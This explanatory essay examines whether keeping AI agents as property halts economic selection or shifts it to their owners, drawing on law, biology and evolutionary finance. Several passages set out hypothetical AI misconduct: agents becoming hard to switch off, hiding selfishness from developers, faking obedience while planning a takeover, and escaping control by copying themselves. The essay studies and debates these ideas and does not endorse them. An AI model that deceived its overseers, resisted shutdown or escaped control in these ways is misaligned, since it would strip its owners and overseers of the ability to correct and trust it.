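# Does Keeping AI Agents as Property Stop Economic Selection, or Shift It to Their Owners?

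## What owning an AI agent means and how economic selection works

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and can act in the world, for example by buying and selling or writing software. An agent is legally property, and it cannot own anything or sign a contract for itself. Its earnings go to its owner, the person or firm that legally holds the agent or the right to run it.

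Writers on the future of AI disagree about whether keeping AI agents as property would stop economic selection in the long run. Economic selection is the process by which those whose resources grow faster come to hold a larger share of all resources. If AI agents could own things, the agents most intent on growing their wealth might end up richer than everyone else, including humans. Agents that own nothing have no wealth to grow, so the process might stop, or it might continue among the people and firms that own them.

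### The legal default

Legal systems in the United States, Europe and Canada distinguish subjects, which hold rights and duties, from objects, which do not. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, surveyed the law on AI and found that courts and legislatures had classified AI systems as objects everywhere they had ruled on the matter. An AI agent's legal position is therefore roughly that of a dog. The victim of a dog bite sues the owner, and the victim of harm by an AI agent must likewise find a human or a company to hold responsible. Companies qualify because they are legal persons, meaning entities that can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued in their own name. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026) explains that, as an object, an AI system cannot own, hold or transfer assets in its own right.

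Ownership is less clear for things an agent makes without being asked. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, imagines a company, Parent, Inc., that builds a tool to look for gaps between existing patents and tells it to generate profit. The tool, Orphan AI, finds valuable inventions that nobody has filed, spawns a new business around them and starts to keep the money. The economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that nobody owns such a spawned agent, since no human ordered its creation. Fagan disagrees and relies on accession, the old doctrine under which the owner of a thing also owns whatever is closely enough connected to it, as the owner of a cow owns its calf and the owner of principal owns the interest. On this view, Parent owns what Orphan AI produces because Parent built it.

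In Fagan's reading of American law, Orphan AI could hardly have set up its company, because a corporation needs legal persons to run it and a limited liability company with no members has an uncertain future after 90 days. All of this is a prediction about what courts would do, since nobody had litigated the ownership of a spawned AI when Fagan wrote. In the harder case, where nobody can trace an agent's owner, Fagan would let whoever first gains control of the agent keep it, so that it does not keep running untaxed and without an owner. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a stricter response to the same worry, a registry for AI agents that would refuse any agent set up to act on its own behalf.

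### What the owner holds

Ownership is a collection of separable rights. According to *Ownership and Possession*, the legal theorist Tony Honoré listed its "standard incidents", which are common to most legal systems. A lecture outline from the Ames Foundation at Harvard briefly explains them. The right to possess is exclusive physical control. The owner also has the right to use the thing and the right to manage it, which means deciding who else may use it and how. The right to the income covers fruits, rents and profits, and the right to the capital allows the owner to consume, waste or destroy the thing. Security protects the owner from having it taken away, and transmissibility lets the owner pass it on.

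Few people who run AI agents hold the full set of ownership rights. The developer of an AI model usually keeps the weights, the billions of numbers that make up the trained model, and sells customers the right to run agents on it. The customer gets the use of the agent and the income from it but cannot sell the model, which the developer can change or withdraw. This arrangement is closer to a lease than to full ownership, but the customer still counts as the owner for the question of who grows richer, because it keeps what the agent earns.

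Economists who study contracts define the owner of an asset as whoever has residual control, the right to decide whatever a contract does not cover. Someone must have this right because every real contract leaves things out. The idea fits AI agents well, since the instructions people give them are very incomplete. "Trade grain futures at a profit" leaves nearly everything open, including which contracts to trade, how much to borrow and what to tell the other side. The agent settles these points itself as it works. The owner's control is the right to step in, change the instruction or switch the agent off. Whether an owner who never steps in still controls anything is one of the main points of dispute about AI as property.

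AI property rights would give AI agents the legal power to hold assets, keep earnings and make contracts in their own name. A trading agent with such rights would book its profits to its own account instead of its owner's, and could spend them on computing power to run itself or put them back into trading without anyone's permission. Lawmakers could grant these rights separately. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats legal personhood as a bundle that lawmakers can split, so an agent might be able to make contracts and face sanctions without having anything like a vote. Courts can arrest and sell a ship to pay a claim when its owner is out of reach, and Leibo and colleagues suggest that a court could similarly seize the working capital of an AI agent that has outlived its owner and pays its own server bills.

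How secure such rights would be depends on where they come from. Alexander and colleagues distinguish persons that the law creates, such as companies, from those it recognises, such as human beings. A legislature can take away a company's rights much more easily than a human being's basic rights. *Against Coercion* (2026) calls for the stronger kind, in which each AI owns its weights and the computing resources it needs to exist, and nobody can take these away. The paper leaves open how to count agents that can be copied, which is a problem for a property system. If an agent with a bank account makes a thousand copies of itself, the bank needs to know which of them may draw on the account.

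### Selection, with and without births

The word "selection" comes from biology, where the standard definition is from Lewontin (1970). *The Units of Selection* reduces Darwin's argument to three conditions: individuals in a population differ (variation), the different types survive and reproduce at different rates (differential success), and offspring resemble their parents in how well they survive and reproduce (heritability). While all three hold, the make-up of the population changes.

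The conditions don't require genes or scarcity. Lewontin's example is two strains of bacteria in a broth with more food than either can eat. Neither strain harms the other, but if one divides faster, it makes up more and more of the mixture. So a growing economy with enough for everybody doesn't rule out economic selection. Slower growers can get richer every year and still end up with almost none of the total wealth.

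Success also depends on the surroundings. Lewontin describes an experiment with strands of RNA copying themselves in a test tube. When the mixture contained a substance that inhibits copying, the original strand took 4.1 minutes to double and a mutant took 2.0. Without the inhibitor, both doubled every minute. Laws, taxes and property rules are part of the surroundings in which firms and fortunes grow, so a legal category could affect selection.

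Some philosophers of biology argue that a population can undergo selection without reproduction, which matters here because fortunes do not reproduce and so may seem unable to meet Lewontin's third condition. Papale (2021), in *Evolution by means of natural selection without reproduction*, discusses the quaking aspen, a tree that often sends up new trunks from its own roots and so becomes an ever larger single organism, in some cases covering over 100 acres. Papale concludes that selection in a minimal sense needs only differences that affect success and some way for the population to retain the resulting changes, which Papale calls memory. Zhang and Li (2025), in *Defending the Importance of Lineage-Forming Reproduction in Evolution by Natural Selection*, reject much of Papale's account but not this part, noting that most scholars accept that a population can undergo weak selection without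 reproduction. In their view, reproduction is needed to build up complex new adaptations such as the eye.

Both halves of that conclusion carry over. Wealth needs no births because it compounds: a fortune that grows faster year after year takes a rising share of the total, and account balances supply the memory. AI models, on the other hand, do have something like births. Developers copy them exactly and train altered successors from them, so selection among models can produce new kinds of agent as well as shift the shares of existing ones. (Zhang and Li confine their argument to biology, so this last step is an extension of it.)

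Persistence is the economic counterpart of heritability. If investment returns were pure luck, some fortunes would still grow faster than others, but no way of investing would consistently outperform the rest. Fagereng, Guiso and colleagues (2020), in *Heterogeneity and Persistence in Returns to Wealth*, tested for persistence with tax records covering everyone in Norway. Between 2005 and 2015 the average real return on net worth was 3.8% a year, with a standard deviation across individuals of 8.6%. Observable characteristics, such as how much people owned and how much risk they took, explained about a third of the variation. Adding a fixed term for each person raised this to about half, so some people did persistently better for reasons the records do not otherwise capture. Persistent differences appeared even in returns on insured bank deposits, where risk should play no part. Returns were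 also correlated between parents and children, although less so at the very top.

A fortune's growth depends on its returns and on its reinvestment rate, the share of those returns that goes back into growth instead of being consumed or given away. *Why Are the Wealthiest So Wealthy?*, by Hubmer, Halvorsen and colleagues, uses Norwegian data from 1993 to 2019 to examine why the richest 0.1% of households had so much more wealth than the median household between the ages of 45 and 64. Higher saving rates accounted for 36% of the gap, inheritances for 31%, higher returns for 28% and labour income for 5%. These are human households from before AI agents, so the figures are little help in predicting how large the effects of AI will be. They do show that the ingredients of economic selection already exist among owners.

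Economists also model this process formally, in a field called evolutionary finance. As *A Numerical Study on the Evolution of Portfolio Rules* recounts, Blume and Easley defined survival and extinction in a market by each trader's long-run share of total wealth, so a trader whose share shrinks towards zero counts as extinct. Sciubba then compared traders who maximise the growth rate of their wealth with traders who weigh average return against risk. The growth maximisers drove the others to extinction, provided both groups invested at the same rate. *Survival investment strategies in a continuous-time market model with competition* (2018) likewise found that the strategies that survive resemble the ones that make wealth grow fastest. Unlike those, however, an investor cannot work out the surviving strategies alone, because they depend on what competitors do, and competitors do not announce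 their plans.

### Whose share grows

The unit of selection is the thing whose share rises or falls. Biologists have used the phrase for several questions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* separates, but this simple sense is enough for economic purposes. The difficulty is that the same event can raise one unit's share and lower another's.

Suppose a family owns a firm that runs a trading agent. The firm starts the year with $100 million, and the agent earns $20 million while total wealth in the economy grows by 8%. The $20 million belongs to the firm. The agent owns nothing, so it has no share of total wealth. If the firm reinvests everything, it finishes with $120 million, and both the firm and the family gain share. If the family instead takes out $15 million and gives it to a hospital, the firm finishes with $105 million. It needed $108 million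 to keep its share, so both the firm and the family lose share even though the agent did very well.

The agent may still have gained by becoming more widely used. If ten other firms hear about the 20% return and license the same model, eleven firms will be using it instead of one, and it will make up a larger share of all trading agents in use. The first firm may replace it with something newer next year. The agent would then lose some of that share, but the family would keep all the money it made.

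Lewontin described biological cases in which selection at two levels works in opposite directions. In one fungus, an abnormal particle multiplies at the expense of the normal one inside the cell, but a fungus that carries only the abnormal kind dies. An AI model could follow the same pattern if it were good at getting firms to adopt it but harmed those firms. Property law determines who receives the money, but it does not by itself determine which models people copy or which firms and families pull ahead.

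The philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates three things that people tend to confuse: the labour, the values that direct it, and the things valued. When parents hire a guard for their children, the guard does the work, the parents' care directs it, and the children are what they care about. In the trading case, the agent does the work, the family's wishes direct it, and the hospital they give money to is among the things they value. Carlsmith expects human labour to become hopelessly uncompetitive with advanced AI, but points out that human values could still compete, because AI agents could do the labour on their behalf. This requires the agents to do what their owners want. Principal-agent slack is the gap between what an agent does and what its owner would want if the owner saw everything. With enough slack, the family's values no longer direct the labour. Even with no slack, Carlsmith thinks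 some values may lose out because of their content. For example, a family that gives away three quarters of its profits has less to reinvest than one that keeps them.

People hold four different views on AI agents as property. Some think human ownership keeps selection under human control, because people decide which agents to copy and which to drop, as farmers decide which animals to breed. Others think selection shifts to the owners and favours the firms and people who delegate the most decisions to AI agents. A third group thinks owners keep the legal title but gradually lose control of what they own. A fourth, as in *Against Coercion*, wants agents to hold property themselves.

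## The view that human ownership keeps selection under human control

The view that ownership keeps humans in charge developed as a reply to Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argued that competition between companies and between militaries will favour AI agents that deceive people, gather power and make themselves hard to switch off, even if nobody sets out to build such agents. In his argument, companies own the agents from the start, and the danger comes from which ones they choose.

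### How competition could favour selfish agents

Hendrycks starts from Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection and finds each in AI development. Agents vary in their goals and abilities. New versions resemble old ones because developers adapt existing models and copy what worked for rivals. Some versions spread much further than others.

To show what would spread, Hendrycks imagines a company whose agent writes advertisements from detailed instructions. After a year of good results, staff stop checking the work. Eventually they only tell the agent to run a new campaign, and they give it a bank account and the power to hire and fire. Companies that still have people check everything are slower and spend more, so they fall behind companies that don't.

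Companies also set limits on their agents. One company might tell its agent never to break the law, while a rival tells its agent only to avoid getting caught. The rival's agent can do everything the law-abiding agent can, and can also break the law. The two agents behave identically most of the time, but occasionally the rival profits from an undetected crime and outperforms the first company. If other companies copy whatever performs best, the looser instruction spreads.

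Something similar happens when people decide what to switch off. Suppose a firm can remove one agent with a click, but another runs half its systems and would be very disruptive to remove. The second agent is more likely to still be running in five years, whether or not it has any wish to survive. Hendrycks calls such behaviour selfish, meaning that it helps an agent's own information spread at the expense of others. In this sense, a cuckoo that lays its eggs in another bird's nest is selfish even though it bears no ill will.

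Hendrycks cites the history of AI as evidence that competition already erodes safety. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that engineers could read. AlphaZero later taught itself chess by playing against itself, and large language models picked up skills that their developers had neither planned nor predicted. At each step, developers got better performance but understood less of what they had built. This is good evidence that developers will trade understanding for performance, but weaker evidence of growing selfishness, since a system that people can't read doesn't necessarily work against them.

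### AI agents as domesticated animals

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that this leads to selfish agents. They start from the idea that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith described several ways populations differ in this respect, such as how faithfully individuals copy themselves and how much their success depends on their own traits rather than on accident. Most computer viruses are a marginal case because they spread at different rates but don't mutate. Empires are also marginal because the more successful ones grow but have no clear births.

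Boudry and Friederich argue that AI development differs greatly from typical biological evolution. Most animals inherit their traits only from their parents, while AI developers borrow freely from competitors, especially when some companies publish their models. Biological change mostly comes in small steps, whereas engineers can redesign a system from scratch. Above all, people with some foresight decide which AI systems survive.

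On their reading, Hendrycks switches between two meanings of natural selection. Lewontin's broad meaning is enough to show that selection applies to AI, but the prediction of selfishness comes from selection in the wild, where nobody chooses which traits are passed on. When people do the selecting, the result depends on what they want.

This is how domestication works. Biologists usually count an animal as domesticated when humans control its reproduction, so house cats only partly qualify, since most choose their own mates. Breeders of many kinds of dog wanted obedience and low aggression, so they killed or refused to breed dogs that attacked people. Lewontin's conditions all held, and these breeders got docile animals, while breeders who wanted fighting dogs got those.

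Boudry and Friederich think AI systems are still domesticated in this sense. GPT-4, their example, did not produce its successor by copying itself in the wild and competing with other models. People chose what to build and what to release. They expect developers to weed out systems that show signs of deceit or a hunger for dominance, which would leave those systems with fewer successors. Property law supports this kind of control, because the owner of a model may copy it, license it or delete it. (The link to property is an extension of their argument, which concerns who controls copying and not who holds legal title.)

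Boudry and Friederich argue that competition between AI companies need not push them into breeding dangerous agents against their own wishes, citing two industries in which competition and safety went together. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and flying has become much safer over the decades. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures at the airline, and the resulting legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power became one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy, even counting its accidents and waste, although critics had predicted that companies racing to build cheap reactors would cut corners.

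Boudry and Friederich attach conditions to both examples. They say competition need not erode safety if customers want safety, regulators enforce standards and courts make companies pay for harm. An airline's customers have an unusually strong interest in safety because they are on the plane. A firm that licenses a trading agent may have less reason to care whether it cheats, since other traders could bear much of the losses.

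### Cowen's two objections

Tyler Cowen had already replied to Hendrycks in a 2023 Marginal Revolution blog post, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* Cowen's first objection was that people copy and recommend the AIs that please them, as when users preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5, so AIs will evolve to please people, at least in the early days. In response to the possibility that some people will want ruthless agents, he asked whether most people want to hire ruthless employees.

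The comparison with employees shows that this objection covers only harm to owners. Few employers want staff who are ruthless towards them, but plenty of people want a lawyer who is ruthless towards the other side. An agent can likewise please its owner and still harm everybody else. Cowen acknowledged that it depends on the context, and wondered whether finance bots would be the ones to end the world.

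The other objection was that people can write incentive contracts for AIs, as they do for human workers. Suppose a trading agent earns $20 million a year on average if it is careful and $12 million if it is careless. The owner takes a fixed $15 million and lets the agent keep whatever is left. Carelessness costs the agent the full $8 million, so it has as much reason to be careful as the owner would. This works if the agent is risk-neutral, so that it cares only about the average and can put up with bad years. A risk-averse agent would want some guaranteed pay, which weakens the incentive. Cowen expects such an agent to shirk somewhat but still do a fair amount of work. If agents shirked completely, people might stop investing in them.

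An owned agent, though, can't keep the surplus from a good year or cover the shortfall in a bad one. Its owner could reward it in other ways, perhaps with more computing power or wider use, if the agent wants these things. But rewarding agents with wider use means copying the ones that please people, so for owned agents the contracts add little to Cowen's point about pleasing people.

Cowen's main complaint was that Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80% without building a formal model, although biology and economics have many such models. The replies from Cowen and from Boudry and Friederich don't include one either, so much of this dispute is about whether AI agents are more like wild animals or dogs.

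### Keeping legal rights with humans

The domestication argument relies on people keeping the power to copy agents and switch them off. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel and the physicist Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, want the law to protect that power. They argue in *The Rights Monster* (2026) that almost any rights for AI would lead step by step to human disempowerment.

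Hoel and Aguirre consider two ways an AI could become a legal person. One is natural personhood, the status of human beings, which they tie to consciousness, and specifically to a unified subject that lasts over time and can feel pleasure and pain. They think current neural networks are unlikely to be conscious. They argue that even if the networks were conscious, they would have the wrong kind of consciousness for personhood, and that this problem gets worse as AI systems increasingly work in swarms.

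The other is juristic personhood, the status companies have. The idea is traditionally credited to Pope Innocent IV, whose 1250 commentary described how a monastery could hold rights without having a soul. Lawmakers might give AI agents the same status for practical reasons, which is where Hoel and Aguirre see the slippery slope.

Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"*, argues that some AIs would use whatever rights they had to press for more, because AIs can argue for their own rights and people find it much easier to see a person in an AI than in a company. Hoel takes rights to be freedom from control, so each new right would leave humans with less power over the agents that hold it. In the extreme case, AIs with a vote could copy themselves until they outnumbered human voters.

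Companies run by AI could be a way around human ownership. Delaware, where many American companies register, is considering a law that would let AI agents run companies. According to Stan (2026), in *Delaware AIC*, the proposal would give an AI agent its own legal entity, which could sign contracts, own property and be sued, within a supervised trial scheme. Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, reported in November that transparency was the big open question. Hoel objects that companies have gained many person-like rights over several centuries, including the right to spend money on influencing elections, and that an AI running a company would gain the use of them all at once. For economic selection, the right to own property matters more than the political rights, because if an AI runs a company and no human owner takes out the profits, they can compound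 for as long as the company lasts.

Hoel and Aguirre make four recommendations:

- Lawmakers should avoid the first steps down the slope, including companies made up only of machines.
- Developers should build "qualiaphobic" AI, meaning neural networks with as little capacity for consciousness as possible, so that denying them rights does them no wrong.
- Natural persons should keep control over AI systems.
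- AI systems should be on a register, and courts should be able to read their decisions, so that nobody can use an AI as a shield against liability.

Idaho and Utah already have statutes that stop courts, agencies and lawmakers from recognising AI, animals or nature as legal persons (Liebman, 2026, *Legislating Nonpersonhood*). Hoel and Aguirre count at least four states with explicit bans on AI personhood but consider the situation unstable, given proposals like Delaware's.

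The slope is a prediction, and the history of companies only partly supports it. The Future of Life Institute's *Should AIs be people too* distinguishes "thin" personhood, the narrow kind given to companies, from the "thick" kind that human citizens have, which includes the vote and free speech. Companies began with the thin kind and have since gained some political rights, as Hoel points out. Yet they still cannot vote in American national elections, despite centuries of trying to influence governments. AI agents might get further because they can argue for themselves, but nobody has evidence on this yet.

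Others dispute the premise that rights mean a loss of control. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that the law could give AIs rights and still let humans shut down a dangerous one, by weighing rights against each other and following due process, and that this would be at least as safe as treating AIs as objects. The idea is plausible, since courts imprison people who have rights. But if an agent behaves well, owns its earnings and reinvests all of them, its share of total wealth could grow every year without anyone having grounds to switch it off. Hoel and Aguirre's approach would prevent this, because agents would own no wealth.

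### What domestication cannot guarantee

Boudry and Friederich grant that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". If an army selects the AI systems that are best at killing, those systems are fully domesticated but still dangerous, just as some dog breeds are dangerous because people bred them to be aggressive. So even perfect human control would only produce agents that suit the people in control.

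They also discuss two ways AI differs from aircraft and reactors. First, engineers know the specific ways a reactor can fail, and regulators can write rules for each, whereas general-purpose AI could cause harm in countless ways. Boudry and Friederich reply that a widely used system is also widely tested, against many human criteria. Second, engineers don't understand how AI models work inside, but Boudry and Friederich point out that breeders managed for centuries without knowing any genetics. This example is only partly reassuring, because potato breeders often ended up with poisonous varieties.

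A harder problem is that a capable AI agent, unlike a dog, could work out what humans are selecting for, and might hide its selfishness until it is safe to show it. Boudry and Friederich agree that a selfish agent with this understanding would try to undermine its own domestication. But they reply that the scenario assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain, because only an agent that is already selfish has a reason to hide it. They add that a truly Darwinian version would need deception to build up over many generations, with each a little more selfish than the last and no developer ever reacting effectively.

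These replies count against Hendrycks's claim that natural selection would create selfishness, but they do less to show that human selection would remove it. Boudry and Friederich set aside a separate argument that selfish behaviour could arise without natural selection, because almost any goal gives an agent reason to stay switched on and acquire resources. Suppose 10 of 100 candidate agents are selfish and 8 of the 10 show it openly. Developers drop those 8, which leaves 92 agents, 2 of them selfish. The share of selfish agents falls from 10% to about 2%, but the 2 that remain are the ones that hide it best. Whether their share then grows depends on whether hidden selfishness helps an agent win users. Hendrycks similarly argues that selecting against selfish behaviour has limited effect on agents that understand their circumstances and can adjust how they act.

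Ownership could even give agents a motive to deceive their owners. *Against Coercion* argues that agents that must act on human values, but may not apply those values to themselves, have every reason to fake obedience and plan a takeover. This assumes that the agents care about their own freedom, so the motive disappears if developers can breed agents that don't.

Finally, Boudry and Friederich concede that AI agents could escape human control. Animals that regain control of their own breeding go feral, and agents could do the same by copying themselves without supervision and competing for money and computing power. Blind selection would then apply, and Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that the results could be very dangerous. They also can't rule out that someone would set up such a contest on purpose. They suggest that sufficiently intelligent escaped agents might plan their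 own development, so selection among them need not be blind. But this wouldn't help the owners, because the agents would be making the choices. Domestication depends on who actually controls the copying, even if the law still names a human owner for every escaped copy.

### Breeders compete too

Even if none of these failures happens, the domestication argument explains only why a breeder's animals come to suit the breeder, not which breeders end up with most of the animals.

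Suppose two farmers have equal amounts of land. One breeds cows for a gentle temper, and the other breeds only for milk. Each gets the herd they wanted. The milk farmer earns more and gradually buys up the other's land, and after thirty years most cows in the district are bad-tempered. The cows were fully domesticated throughout, and the farmers controlled the breeding of every calf, but the district still ended up with the kind of cow one of them had tried to avoid.

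Hendrycks anticipated the breeding objection in an appendix to the 2023 paper, arguing that people who choose AI agents often have little real choice because they need whatever agent keeps them competitive. A manager who insists on a more scrupulous agent may lose to a firm that doesn't. Hendrycks therefore sees little point in separating artificial selection from natural selection, and regards nearly all commercial AI development as natural selection.

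That conclusion goes too far, since regulators and customers sometimes change which products succeed, as they did in aviation. But Boudry and Friederich don't fully answer the point either. They doubt that selfish agents will have an advantage as long as people enforce criteria that differ from those of blind selection, and they count profit among these criteria, along with consumer satisfaction, regulation and safety protocols. Regulation and safety protocols can work against the pursuit of resources, but profit is a gain in resources. An owner who selects agents for profit and reinvests all of it is selecting for growth.

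Their nuclear example has the same weakness. They report that some analysts think safety rules became excessive and badly held back the industry's growth. If those analysts are right, nuclear companies became safer but grew less than they otherwise would have.

The fact that economic growth is only a marginal case of Darwinian evolution also doesn't support this view. Empires are marginal cases too, and some of them still came to rule much of the world.

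Hoel and Aguirre's proposal would not stop selection among owners, even if regulators could perfectly enforce a rule that a natural person must control every AI agent. An owner who reads each trade before approving it would satisfy the rule, but so might one who has told the agent to make as much money as possible and checks the balance once a year. If the second owner's fortune grows faster, a rising share of the economy's agents will act on that owner's wishes.

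## The view that selection moves to the owners

Keeping AI agents as property stops them from building up their own wealth, but their owners can still do so. Some writers expect competition among owners to become very one-sided once machines do most of the work. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) argue that the economist Thomas Piketty was probably wrong that inequality tended to grow indefinitely in the past, but is probably right about the future. In Patel's summary, the descendants of "the most patient and sophisticated of today's AI investors" would end up controlling all the galaxies. This forecast concerns only investors and their heirs, so it doesn't depend on AI agents owning anything.

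### How one fortune outgrows another

A fortune's growth rate is its rate of return multiplied by the share of returns its owner reinvests. Suppose Rosa and Tom each have $100 million, and their AI agents earn 10% a year. Rosa reinvests 90% of the returns and spends the rest, so her fortune grows by 9% a year. Tom reinvests half, so his grows by 5%.

| Years | Rosa | Tom | Rosa's share of the total |
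|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million | 50% |
| 25 | $862 million | $339 million | 72% |
| 50 | $7.4 billion | $1.1 billion | 87% |
| 100 | $553 billion | $13 billion | 98% |

Tom still does well. After a century he is more than a hundred times richer than when he started, and for the first 43 years he spends more each year than Rosa does. After that she spends more, because 1% of her much larger fortune exceeds 5% of his.

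Tom's falling share matters most when he wants to buy something in fixed supply, such as land. After 50 years, the two fortunes together have grown 43-fold, but Tom's has grown only 11-fold. If land prices rose in proportion to total wealth, Tom could afford about a quarter as much land as at the start.

Higher returns speed this up even if nobody becomes greedier. At a 10% return, Rosa needs 62 years to become ten times as rich as Tom. If better agents earned both of them 30%, her wealth would grow by 27% a year and his by 15%, and she would need only 23 years.

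Delegation affects the sum by changing the rate of return. Suppose Mei personally approves each trade her agent proposes, and the delays reduce her return to 8%. Even if she reinvests every cent, her fortune grows by only 8% a year and slowly falls behind Rosa's. The 8% is an assumption, and it would take data on firms to show whether hands-off owners really earn more.

The sum has no term for whether AI agents may own property, but the law does affect who takes part. An agent with its own bank account and no interest in spending could reinvest everything and increase its wealth by 10% a year, faster than Rosa. Denying agents property removes that competitor, but Rosa could still tell her own agent to reinvest everything.

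If the arithmetic is this simple, why don't a few families already own almost everything? Piketty's answer was that shocks such as large wars and "prodigal sons" who squander their inheritance set accumulation back. Trammell and Patel's explanation is that capital has always needed workers. When there are more hammers than hands to use them, an extra hammer is worth little and workers become more valuable, so accumulating capital has tended to lower its own return. Full automation would remove this limit, because machines could use the hammers too.

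The economist Brian Albrecht objects in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that capital can outgrow labour without limit only if its return always exceeds depreciation plus the compensation savers require for waiting. He considers this assumption extreme, and it may well be, but Rosa can gain on Tom without it. She needs only a positive return and a higher reinvestment rate than he has. If returns fell to 2%, she would still pull ahead, but a tenfold lead would take about 290 years, and her family's circumstances could change a lot in that time.

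### From profits to the survival index

Since the middle of the last century, economists have argued about whether markets select for particular kinds of behaviour, starting with the behaviour of firms. Critics of the standard theory said that managers had neither the information nor the tools to maximise profits. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, trace the reply to Armen Alchian, who argued in 1950 that managers' reasoning didn't matter, because firms that made profits would survive however they had made them. Alchian noted that survivors need only beat their actual rivals, so an inefficient firm can survive if its rivals are even less efficient.

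In 1953, Milton Friedman made the stronger claim that businesses that act as if they were maximising profits, whatever their reasons, will prosper and gain resources to expand, while others will tend to lose theirs. He concluded that economists could assume firms maximise profits, since natural selection would remove those that didn't.

Sidney Winter and Richard Nelson later modeled this process, which neither Alchian nor Friedman had done. They used retained earnings, the profits that a firm keeps and reinvests. In the model, prices are fixed and every firm has access to the same technology. The most profitable firms have the most to reinvest, so they grow fastest and eventually dominate. This is close to the calculation for Rosa and Tom, except that the differences come from profits instead of spending habits.

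For investors, the most precise result is the survival index, which *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) defines as the logarithm of a trader's discount factor minus the error in the trader's beliefs. The discount factor measures patience. Someone with a discount factor of 0.95 values a unit of satisfaction next year at 95% of one today. The error is the relative entropy between the true probabilities and the believed ones, which is the average, weighted by the true probabilities, of the logarithm of each outcome's true probability divided by its believed probability. It is zero if the beliefs are right and positive otherwise.

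A bet on the harvest shows why errors are costly. Suppose the true chance of a good harvest is 60%. Tom's agent estimates it correctly, but Rosa's estimates 50%. Each bets $100, divided between the two outcomes according to these estimates, and they share the $200 pot in proportion to what each bet on the outcome that occurs. After a good harvest, Tom collects $109 and Rosa $91. After a bad one, Tom collects $89 and Rosa $111. Rosa wins four years in ten, but if both keep betting all they have, Tom's fortune grows about 2% a year faster than hers in the long run. He would be ten times as rich as her after roughly 114 harvests.

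Patience can make up for mistaken beliefs. Suppose Rosa's discount factor is 0.98 and Tom's is 0.95. Rosa's index is then about −0.040, after subtracting 0.020 for her mistakes, while Tom's is −0.051. Because her index is higher, Rosa eventually holds all the money, although Tom's agent was right about the harvest. Blume and Easley point out that market prices would then settle on the wrong odds, because they would reflect only her beliefs.

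Their theorem is that every trader whose index is below the highest in the market vanishes, meaning their consumption falls towards zero. It assumes a finite number of traders and complete markets, in which people can trade claims on every possible outcome. It also assumes that the economy's total output stays within fixed limits, so selection doesn't need economic growth. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) had already shown that under such conditions survival depends only on discount factors and beliefs, and not on attitudes to risk.

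The index doesn't include AI, but AI agents could affect it in two ways. Better forecasts would reduce the error in an owner's beliefs, and faster trading would fit more bets into a year. If the harvest bet took place every trading day, Tom would reach his tenfold lead in under six months. Real markets don't offer such a favorable bet every day, so the example only shows that the speed of selection depends on the number of trades as well as on how much time passes.

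### Firms that keep their earnings

Friedman's claim that profit-maximisers survive is doubtful once profits are uncertain. *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (Dutta and Radner, 1999) models a firm that starts with some cash, earns an unpredictable amount over time, and fails if the cash runs out. The entrepreneur decides how much to pay out. Maximising profit here means maximising the expected total of payouts, with later ones discounted.

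Cash kept in a firm protects it against a run of losses, but the owners can't spend that cash. Each extra dollar adds less protection than the last, so above some level a profit-maximising firm pays out any further cash. Suppose this level is $50 million. However well the firm does, it never holds more than that, so there is always some chance that a run of losses will use it all up. Dutta and Radner prove that a profit-maximising firm eventually fails with probability 1, and that the expected time until it fails is finite.

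Firms that keep more of their earnings can survive forever. In the simplest example, a firm pays out a fixed amount w each year, less than its average earnings m. If it starts with cash y, and s is the variance of its yearly earnings, its chance of never failing is 1 − exp(−2(m − w)y/s). If a firm has $20 million in cash and earns $10 million a year on average, with a standard deviation of $15 million, paying out $5 million a year gives it a 59% chance of surviving forever. Paying out $1 million a year raises the chance to 80%.

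Such firms can still find investors. The most productive ones can offer the going rate of return and still have money left over, so Dutta and Radner conclude that after a long time practically all surviving firms will be ones that did not maximise profits. They recognise that the threat of a takeover could stop managers from hoarding cash. Letting failing firms raise new money changes little as long as each rescue costs more than the last. The result breaks down if everybody can copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit, because investors would then fund only profit-maximisers. AI agents might bring some industries closer to this, since developers can copy software exactly. But any delay in copying, however short, restores the result.

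The theorem concerns firms, and what is bad for a firm may be good for its owner. If Rosa's firm pays her large dividends for 40 years and then collapses, her share of total wealth may still have risen the whole time, provided she invested the dividends in other firms. Dutta and Radner's result therefore supports the idea that firms that retain more of their earnings will come to outnumber the rest, but it doesn't show which owners will end up richest.

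### Where market selection goes wrong

Real markets are not complete, and in an incomplete market a trader with false beliefs can grow richer than one with true beliefs. Blume and Easley give an example in which two traders buy the same asset. One correctly expects it to double their money each period, and the other wrongly expects it to triple, so the optimist saves more. The realist's share of their combined wealth falls from half to less than 2% in ten periods. In a complete market, the realist could profit by betting against the optimist, but nobody in the example offers that bet. Similarly, owners who overestimate what their AI agents will earn might outgrow those who judge correctly, if the mistake makes them save more and others can't bet against them.

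Nelson and Winter's model also keeps prices fixed, but in a real economy, as one type of firm grows, it changes the prices that everybody faces. Blume and Easley report that once prices can move, each firm's profitability depends on how capital is spread among all the firms. Selection may then never settle down, and inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones. An owner's advantage could disappear in a similar way. A trading agent that profits from other traders' mistakes will earn less once those traders have lost most of their money.

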